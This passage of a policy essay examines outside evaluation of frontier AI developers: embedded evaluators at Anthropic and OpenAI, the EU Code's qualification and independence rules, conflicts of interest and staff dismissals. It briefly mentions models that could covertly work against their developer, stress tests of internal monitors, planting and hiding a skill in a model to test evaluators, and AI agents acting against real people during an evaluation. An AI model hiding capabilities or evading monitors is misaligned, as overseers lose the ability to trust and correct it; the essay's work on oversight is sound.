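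This suggests that evaluators with deep access don't simply repeat the company's view. But the public has a harder time checking how METR reached its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the larger study published on the same day, omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

### What OpenAI has delivered

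OpenAI had already let outsiders examine its internal systems twice, once to investigate the July incident and once to stress-test its internal monitoring. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, spent three weeks on the stress test and found several new weaknesses.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models, and Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. The table compares three of these agreements to Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

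| Arrangement | Purpose | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risk assessments of the company | Employee-like, from Anthropic's offices |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and staff |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
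| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs | Models' internal workings |

Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and has a preliminary agreement for another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which would make it closer to consulting than to outside scrutiny.

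Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. It says assessors receive "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo is equally careful, calling the project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations, with "scoped rules of access".

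Mowshowitz is right about the gap, though it limits what evaluators can examine more than what they can ask. Apollo's four areas at OpenAI match the four claims it had published in October, so OpenAI seems to have let Apollo choose its questions. But Apollo gets only *selected* models and checkpoints in the first stage, and METR's first phase covers one run. If METR found signs in the records of a problem in a different run, it might have to negotiate for access, while an employee could presumably go and look. How such requests are handled would be a fair test of the pilot.

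Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what its chief executive promised, at least on paper. OpenAI has been more specific about what its evaluators will examine, so readers can check whether it follows through. It's too early to call either arrangement continuous assessment in practice, since METR's team started in October and Apollo's agreement ends after four months.

### Leaks, lawsuits and staff time

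Evaluators inside a company can learn things unrelated to safety, for example by overhearing a discussion of the next model's design or picking up engineers' tricks for improving an agent. A rival would value that knowledge, and some of it could help criminals. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests restricting evaluators to the systems relevant to their work, seating them away from unrelated teams, logging what they do and screening what they take out. Contracts could also require them to wait before joining a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. An evaluator with such a contract could be less of a leak risk than an employee who is free to join a rival immediately.

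Evaluators' security needs attention too. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access to public models, and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Incidents like these are a good reason to keep the most sensitive material on the developer's premises.

Developers also fear what evaluators might find. An evaluator could discover that a monitor failed after the company had publicly praised it, and a court could later demand the evaluator's notes. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal judge ordered the company to produce a security consultant's forensic report. Contracts can require evaluators to warn the developer of any such demand and to ask the court for confidential treatment. Developers can also check drafts for factual errors and publish a reply.

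The GovAI team acknowledges that developers will mostly have to accept this risk, since the assessment is meant to find problems. One option it lists, an exit clause that lets the developer withdraw before publication, would defeat that purpose, because a company would be most tempted to use it when the findings were bad. A voluntary system is also unfair, because it exposes the companies that take part to embarrassment and lawsuits while protecting those that refuse. That is an argument for making embedded assessment compulsory, but so far Congress has only a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside the companies.

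Continuous access takes staff time, but the burden looks manageable. Somebody has to vet the evaluators, equip them, supervise their access and answer their questions. Standard contracts and a single liaison at the company would help, and much of the work resembles taking on new employees. The GovAI team compares this burden with the damage from an incident, citing OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face break-in caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The comparison somewhat favors continuous access, because nobody can show that embedded evaluators would have prevented the break-in.

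### Who would still test the models?

The shortage of evaluators is the hardest objection to answer. Six people working in Anthropic's offices are not testing other companies' models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* accepts that organisations may have to move people away from pre-deployment tests and research. METR had already skipped a direct evaluation of GPT-5.5 while it worked on a longer assessment of OpenAI.

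METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend far more. But training someone to tell a harmless oddity in a training run from a dangerous one takes time, and many people who already have that skill work for the developers. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Putting inexperienced people inside the companies would satisfy the promises, but the public would learn little.

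Supporters of continuous access still support tests before release, but they object to treating them as the only form of outside scrutiny. METR published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Altman's pledge, and Apollo's second claim depends on strong evaluations.

A release also exposes the model to strangers who may try to misuse it. An evaluator who spent the autumn studying the company's agents may know little about whether the model's safeguards would stop a determined customer from getting help with a pathogen. SecureBio's tests and the UK institute's attempts to break the safeguards address that question directly.

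Evaluators who already work inside the company could improve the final test. They would know which earlier versions behaved strangely, and they would have some of the information that METR lacked when it tested Mythos 5. Outsiders can also run the same test on models from several companies and compare the results, which is difficult when evaluators pursue different leads in each investigation.

Most developers have no embedded evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have made the firmest commitments to embedding them, and both were already among the companies that named their outside testers. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of June 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral named no outside testers for their leading models. An ordinary test before release would be a large improvement at those three companies, and evaluators could start one without waiting to be embedded.

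## What makes an evaluator qualified

Kalkar and colleagues point out that no institution yet accredits or certifies evaluators of AI models, and that nobody has settled the criteria for doing so. A developer such as Mistral or DeepSeek therefore has no official list of competent evaluators to choose from. The EU's Code of Practice has a short list of requirements, which developers apply themselves when they choose an evaluator. Specialists disagree about whether such a list can identify a good team, and about who should do the checking.

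### What the Code requires

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, an external evaluator is adequately qualified if it meets three requirements:

1. It has significant expertise in the risk in question, and is skilled and experienced in evaluating models.
2. It has appropriate internal and external information security.
3. It has agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any.

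An evaluation team should have both expertise in the risk and experience with models, because a team with only one of them can get a wrong answer without noticing. A virologist who has never tested a model may take its first poor answer as the best it can do. An engineer who knows no virology may accept a laboratory protocol that looks professional but would never work.

The security requirement protects both the test and the model, which may have no safeguards during testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for a profession of AI auditors, notes that in biosecurity even the questions and answer keys may be too dangerous to publish. The Code doesn't define "appropriate" security or list containment among the qualifications. A team could keep every document secret and still let an agent reach the open internet during a test. This is a practical worry, because AI agents acted against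 real people during one of the UK institute's evaluations.

The confidentiality requirement is the easiest to check because a signed contract satisfies it, but meeting it does not show that an evaluator is competent. Evaluators who could read or alter an unreleased model's weights may also have to pass a background check, as the developer's employees and contractors do.

### Doctorates, methods and years of work

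Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires teams that run evaluations, including the developer's own, to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk. This presumably applies to external evaluators' teams too, because external evaluators have to follow all of Appendix 3. The appendix suggests three kinds of evidence, any of which can count.

| Evidence | What it helps to show | What it can miss |
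|---|---|---|
| A doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience | Training in research and in weighing evidence | Whether the person knows how AI models behave and fail |
| A published method for evaluating the risk, either peer-reviewed or widely used | The ability to design a test that other specialists accept | Whether the person can draw out a new model's abilities, or whether the test is now too easy |
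| Three years' work in a relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new | Practical knowledge that people rarely write down | How good the work was, and whether it is still relevant |

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), which examines the shortage of people who can write hard tests for AI, argues that even a highly credentialed professional will write poor tests of the most capable AI systems if they don't know what AI systems can do.

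The Code calls these qualifications "indicative", so a developer can accept a self-taught engineer or reject a professor. This is fair to unusual candidates, but two developers could in good faith reach opposite conclusions about the same team. A developer may simply rely on the evaluator's assurance that the team has enough staff.

Appendix 3.2 sets a more demanding standard, requiring evaluators to be at least as good at eliciting a model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it. For a cyber test, those people could be a skilled criminal group. This is the right comparison, but evaluators' CVs don't give a developer enough information to make it.

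### Why it takes a team

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model would help a novice make a dangerous virus. A biologist has to choose tasks that would matter in a real attempt and judge the model's answers. An elicitation engineer has to draw out the model's best performance and check whether a software bug is lowering the score. Someone also has to work out how much the results prove.

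The need for statistical skill is easy to underestimate. Suppose 10 volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in task with the model's help and 10 attempt it without, and six succeed with the model against four without. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about one time in three. With 100 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, chance would produce such a gap less than one time in 200. A biologist and an engineer might both take the smaller trial's result for a real boost, and Appendix 3.4 doesn't mention statistics.

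*The Benchmark Ceiling* says that few people combine subject knowledge, judgement, familiarity with AI failures and skill in designing tests. It adds that ten thousand less expert evaluators can't replace a hundred very good ones, because most of their questions would be too easy for frontier models. This is plausible for writing hard questions, but it doesn't follow that everyone who runs a test needs all four abilities, since a team can divide the work.

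An organisation that lacks a specialist can also bring one in from outside. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a lead auditor who hires specialist subcontractors and takes responsibility for the whole audit. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise allow groups of organisations to work together if one of them remains accountable. Otherwise, biologists and engineers working on the same evaluation could blame each other for a missed danger.

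### Checking two invented teams

Two invented teams, Alder and Birch, offer to test a model for biological risk.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Two virologists with doctorates and a biostatistician | Three engineers and a biologist who spent four years in a vaccine laboratory |
| Expertise in the risk | Yes | Probably, but it depends on one person |
| Experience in evaluating models | None | Wrote a widely used test of AI models' biological knowledge |
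| Information security | Restricted systems at a university | Staff use their own laptops |
| Confidentiality | Will sign | Will sign |
| Indicative qualifications | Doctorates and years of work | A published method and years of work |

The Alder and Birch teams each have more than one of the indicative qualifications, but neither is adequately qualified, because Alder has never evaluated a model and Birch has poor security.

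Birch could fix its problem within weeks by buying and securing new machines or by borrowing company-managed devices from the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists such devices among the possible security terms. Alder needs practice, which takes longer, though it could start on a model that anyone can download, such as gpt-oss. The quickest solution might be a joint team of Birch's engineers and Alder's virologists and statistician, working on the university's systems.

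Because the developer applies the criteria, it could misuse them. It might hire Alder for the doctorates and get a weak test. Or it might reject Birch over the laptops, report that it had found no qualified evaluator, and use the Code's exemption for failed searches. The AI Office should be sceptical of such a report if the developer could have solved the problem by lending Birch four laptops.

The AI Office has begun to clarify what makes an evaluator qualified. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, it invited experts to an online workshop on the qualifications and independence that external evaluators should have. It planned to choose participants with experience in high-quality evaluations, a record in AI governance, or both.

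### Other ways to check

Under California's SB 813, a state agency checks verifiers' qualifications. According to the final text reproduced by GovBuddy, an organisation seeking designation as a verifier must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency has to consider whether the applicant's staff have "sufficient technical expertise". That phrase is as vague as anything in the Code, but a public body will interpret it. The agency will also need procedures for suspending a verifier over cybersecurity lapses or conduct that casts doubt on its competence.

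Kalkar and colleagues want designation to cover only a defined kind of work. A verifier that is good at assessing AI tutors shouldn't automatically get permission to assess cyberattack capabilities. Similar limits may make sense even within biology, where the Frontier Model Forum sorts evaluations by method as well as by subject.

With accreditation, one body would certify individual evaluators and a second would check that the certifier's exams and procedures were sound. Kalkar and colleagues suggest modelling the certificate on one for AI governance professionals, and cite a privacy certificate that holders must renew every two years. Two years looks too long for frontier AI because, by their figures, a leading lab releases a new model about every two months. One company could release a dozen models before an evaluator had to renew.

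Aviation is further ahead than AI in setting qualifications for auditors. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, notes that outside auditors in American aviation certification must complete training in a specific quality standard. Fewer than 5% of the AI studies it covers refer to any established standard or certification, and over half don't specify the auditor's role. However, about two thirds of the studies are concepts or proposals, so these figures describe what researchers write more than what working auditors do.

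Proficiency tests measure skill more directly. Forensic laboratories use them to check how well their analysts perform, and Kalkar and colleagues want something similar for AI evaluators. An international standard, ISO/IEC 17043, already covers the organisations that run such tests.

An AI version could use cases with known answers. The organiser might train a model to solve 70% of a set of harmless chemistry problems, then train it to hide the skill. A team that reported 65% would have done well, while one that reported 20% would have missed most of the ability. The organiser should also include a model that lacks the skill, to catch teams that report a hidden skill in every model. Kalkar and colleagues would include such cases in routine work where possible, so that evaluators don't know which cases are tests.

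Known-answer tests are limited because the organiser knows the answer only by having planted the ability, while a new frontier model may have abilities that nobody planted or expected. A team can also apply a bad method perfectly. Forensic scientists separately review whether a technique works at all, and Kalkar and colleagues want equivalent studies for AI evaluation. Even so, a known-answer test would be better evidence of whether Alder and Birch are qualified than their CVs are.

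The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes it as a set of minimum conditions for a particular evaluation, such as enough access, time and computing power, and freedom to choose methods. It doesn't measure the evaluator's skill. An unskilled team could meet every condition and still miss a dangerous capability, so AEF-1 complements a proficiency test but can't replace one.

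### How many evaluators there are

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public measurements of auditing capacity, which suggests that nobody has a reliable count. The available figures differ mainly because they measure different things. According to the European Commission, more than 70 organisations attended the AI Office's workshop for evaluators in December 2024, but attendance doesn't show that an organisation can test a frontier model.

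The Future of Life Institute's comparison of June 2026 gives a narrower count. Developers named 12 private organisations and the British and American government institutes as testers. Only three of the private organisations, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, were named by more than one developer. This count leaves out METR, which had skipped GPT-5.5, and includes some firms that may only have helped to design tests. Still, very few private organisations seem to have recent experience at several leading developers.

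Evaluators' specialities are uneven too, and none focuses on manipulation the way SecureBio focuses on biological risks. The European Commission can also draw on the 60 independent experts on its scientific panel, but it describes their role as supporting the AI Office's enforcement work, and developers can't hire the panel to meet the Code.

Most of the evaluation capacity is in a few rich countries. Adan and colleagues examined the three published joint testing exercises of the international network of government institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and Britain, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis, but there is no record of Kenya running a model.

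Adan and colleagues note that this doesn't settle whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone. But it does show how experience accumulates. If the same institutes always run the models, only they gain the experience that a rule like the Code's requires. Money and equipment matter too. According to a United Nations figure they cite, 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power.

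### How strict the entry rules should be

Supporters of strict rules worry that a weak team could find nothing wrong with a dangerous model, and that the developer could then cite the clean result to customers and regulators. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with the power to accredit AI auditors and revoke their credentials. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* bases its proposal on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies and argues for building trusted institutions before the first disaster.

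The opposing worry is that strict rules would limit the field to its current evaluators. Requiring experience favours teams that developers have already given access to frontier models. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, outside evaluators are valuable partly because their varied expertise reflects how people really use AI. A rule written around computer science and biology could exclude a specialist in fraud, or a disability advocate who knows how a system fails the people who depend on it. Kalkar and colleagues want grants for newcomers and lighter paperwork for small organisations.

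Strict rules may also be premature. NIST plans to leave specific methods out of its proposed standard for testing AI because the methods are changing quickly, and an entry exam for evaluators could go out of date just as fast.

*Frontier AI Auditing* and Kalkar and colleagues both call for certificates and a large, varied pool of evaluators. They differ mostly on how much to require of newcomers before they can start.

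The qualifications an evaluator needs should depend on what it reports. If an unknown team finds a way to make a model help with a weapon, the developer can repeat the steps and check the result, so the team's qualifications hardly matter. If the team finds nothing, it may have missed something that a more skilled team would have found. It would therefore make sense to accept evidence of danger from almost anyone, but to rely on a finding of no danger only from a team that has shown it can find hidden abilities. Strict security rules are justified for any team that handles an unreleased model, because a leak does the same damage whoever causes it.

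Newcomers could then qualify whatever their degrees. They could practise on public models, join a larger team as subcontractors, and take the known-answer test when they felt ready.

### What data would settle it

The most useful experiment would give the same model, access and time to a dozen teams with different backgrounds. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If teams that all met the Code's criteria gave very different answers, the criteria would be too loose to support an all-clear. Teams could also agree because they all missed the same thing, so the experiment should include some models with hidden abilities that the organisers already know about.

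The scores could then be compared with the teams' qualifications. If teams with doctorates or published methods found many more of the hidden abilities, the case for strict entry rules would be much stronger. If newcomers and people from other disciplines did as well, or found different abilities, those rules would keep out useful people.

The AI Office could also ask developers which evaluators they turned down and why. If most of those teams lacked expertise, the field would need training. If most lacked secure computers or experience with unreleased models, developers could solve much of the shortage of qualified evaluators themselves.

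## What makes an evaluator independent

A team skilled enough to find a hidden danger may still have reasons to play it down. The EU's Code of Practice therefore requires external evaluators to be independent as well as qualified. An evaluator counts as "independent external" if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control.

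A subsidiary of the developer clearly fails this test, and so does a consultancy with no other client. The definition is less helpful for a nonprofit that takes no money but relies on free use of the developer's models, or for a researcher whose closest friends work at the company. It also covers only ties to the developer whose model is being evaluated. A firm owned by a rival could pass, although the rival might gain from a harsh report. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds a similar gap in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them.

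Adan and colleagues use a broader definition, under which independent evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their computing power. They must also be able to run and repeat their tests over time. A team that can publish whatever it likes would still fall short if its computing credits ran out halfway through its tests. In the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure were at most partially independent.

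### Money

According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research charges market rates, its pay never depends on the results, and staff with a financial interest in a company recuse themselves. These rules remove the most direct incentive to bias the results, but an evaluator that depends on fees still needs clients to hire it again.

METR avoids fees and relies mainly on donations. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. Its supporters include foundations, private individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office, which may have to decide whether a developer that used METR has met the Code's independence requirement.

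Donors can also have stakes in AI companies, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose those stakes. METR's list of supporters mentions recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The tie is weak because METR has many donors, but readers of its reports on Anthropic might want to know about it.

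METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning free use of their models, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. These uses deserve different treatment. An evaluator can't test a model without running it, so giving it free tokens for a test is like letting an inspector into a factory. Free tokens for METR's own programming are a gift, because METR would otherwise have to buy them. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls, but credits from a provider as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. METR could reduce its dependence on developers by paying the normal price for everything except the tests, at some cost to its donors.

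Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the embedded evaluators but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so the firm as a whole hardly depends on Anthropic.

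A firm's size doesn't guarantee its independence, because the staff who handle an account can depend on it even if the firm doesn't. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, but the partners who handled the account depended on it heavily. At Accenture, the same concern would apply to the Faculty staff who lead the work for Anthropic. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, and it could lose some of that business if its report frightened customers away from Claude.

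A possible takeover creates another financial tie. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator that might later sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer now, even if the evaluation is free.

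### Access the developer can withdraw

Kalkar and colleagues point out that the developer controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator or commissions and pays one. An evaluator that annoys a developer may not be invited back, and it can do little frontier evaluation without access to frontier models.

METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relationships with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI influenced the project's design and smaller judgement calls. It rarely contested redactions, tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". Leaving out weak claims is good practice provided that the evaluator treats flattering claims the same way, but readers of the report can't check whether METR did.

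The companies could also leave the project silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information. This is more worrying than the missing claims, because a company could have read a damaging private report and withdrawn without the public knowing it had taken part. If only companies with tolerable results stay, a series of such public reports will make the industry look safer than it is.

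A developer can also influence the result by choosing what the evaluator examines. The first phase of METR's November agreement with OpenAI covers only one training run, so METR could report honestly and still miss a problem in another run. An evaluator in that position should at least say who chose the scope and what it asked to see but couldn't.

### Who controls the report

Contract excerpts from 2025 show that evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Agreements from 2026 generally give AI companies less power over publication, although Anthropic kept a full veto over one METR review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, which came out in October. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over what METR's new team inside the company publishes.

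| Arrangement | What the company could do | What the evaluator could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Leave silently, or redact its own non-public information; it could not block the industry-wide report | Whether redactions mattered greatly to the conclusions, in METR's judgement |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part of it | That Anthropic made no redactions |
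| METR's two reports on automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on the missing material |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

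Anthropic had the most power over the October review but used it the least. After hearing from the company, METR made minor wording changes and improved some of its methodology, but changed none of its conclusions. The published review called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The difference is probably due less to the contract than to METR's deeper access in November, which gave Anthropic much more to redact.

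Anthropic said the November redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is believable, since the study measured how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research, and rivals would want to know how. But METR also says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where competent people might disagree. METR helped them somewhat by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

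Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule about publishing what Apollo learns in conversation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the information that evaluators are least likely to find in documents.

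### Jobs, friends and shared beliefs

Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who founded an AI company with his sister, gave her his shares and left to start an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating her company, she offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity. He worries that he would lose the job and future invitations if he wrote a critical report. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 has gaps at each of these points. Its employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers, and its rules are lenient about family, friends and colleagues.

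The case is exaggerated, but the job offer is realistic. Developers and evaluators recruit from the same small group of people, and developers can pay far more. Merely thinking that an offer might come next year is enough to put pressure on an evaluator.

Beliefs that an evaluator shares with a developer are harder to disclose than stock or job offers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI risk. Many people at Anthropic have similar ties. Such beliefs can make an evaluator harsher, because someone who fears a catastrophe has a strong reason to report signs of one. They can also lead the evaluator and the developer to neglect the same harms, such as fraud or discrimination, or to agree too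 easily that a careful company should keep building more powerful models.

Kalkar and colleagues would limit the damage by having lawmakers, not evaluators, decide which risks need regulation. A developer could also use evaluators with different ties. Accenture's consultants probably have fewer friends in AI safety than METR's researchers, and stronger commercial reasons to favor AI. If both found the same weakness, their personal or commercial ties would not easily explain the agreement.

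### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact when OpenAI asked it to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. The three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

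OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information by going outside company procedures. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no further details of what each person had done.

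The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff never completed her request to remove it. Balesni thinks OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three also deny leaking concerns to The Information about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model.

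The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding the details of a personnel case, and an employee can break confidentiality rules while working with an approved evaluator. But if Korbak's account is accurate, a company's official contact for an outside investigation lost his job over how he handled that role. Even if it is inaccurate, employees who don't know which rule he broke will probably tell evaluators less.

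The letter raised the concern that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI didn't end the work, and it signed a new agreement with METR in November. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI narrowed the access, because the new agreement covers a different subject from the summer investigation. A written list of what staff may tell evaluators, agreed before an engagement starts, would protect OpenAI's secrets and make similar disputes easier to judge.

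### Can METR check Anthropic?

When Dario Amodei promised to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic, he named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Four days after Altman made a similar promise, Gyges (2026) answered with a flat no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

Gyges' most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges appreciates the disclosure but thinks it understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and by that standard METR might have to recuse itself.

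The financial links are less direct. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is a leading funder of nonprofit work on AI, and Gyges says Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient once funded the organisation that METR split off from. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that this money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

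Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to follow what thousands of people at Anthropic are doing, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic could ask METR to leave, whereas a bank supervisor can call on the law. Gyges would have preferred a legal agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

The best available reply is Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, and wasn't responding to Gyges directly. Under this proposal, outside scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could assess the difficult judgements for themselves. Companies would also find it harder to get away with choosing an overly friendly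 evaluator, because other scientists could see that the work was weak. Cotra's example is METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which explained its methods in an appendix but didn't include the prompts or code.

Cotra also thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, since companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have evaluators produce new evidence. She thereby concedes much of Gyges's argument, because producing evidence is a different job from supervising a bank. METR has said in the past that it didn't claim to audit anyone or to provide meaningful oversight.

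Her argument works well for the Hugging Face report and much less well for the November study of Anthropic, where most of the best evidence is missing. Having friends in the company matters little when everyone can read the logs, but it matters more when readers must rely on METR's interpretation.

Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, and that its ties would be unacceptable in a financial auditor. But the title's question covers two jobs, and METR can do the first, which is to find problems and tell the public. It did so in October under a full veto. The second job, preventing Anthropic from ignoring those problems, would take a regulator, and METR would not be a regulator even if it had no social ties.

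### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes outside checkers honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The state licensed the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

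They worked with 473 plants over two years. A random draw left 240 plants under the old rules and put 233 under new ones, which changed several things together:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant couldn't choose a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so an unwelcome reading cost them nothing.
3. Technical staff from engineering colleges returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
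4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust in the smoke). The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by faulty instruments. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters, whom the regulator was most likely to punish.

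Licensing had not kept the old auditors honest. AI developers also choose their own evaluators, so accreditation may not solve the problem there either. The plants got the first three changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed, and a central fund without the rechecks may not produce the same result.

The AI industry also differs from Gujarat's in ways that make it hard to copy Gujarat's approach directly. Chimney emissions have a legal limit and can be measured with an instrument, so a second team can repeat the reading within days. Some AI tests are almost as easy to check. For example, another team could rerun a cyberattack exercise on the same model and compare the scores. But nobody can check METR's view that catastrophic risk was low just by repeating a measurement, because that view also rests on judgement.

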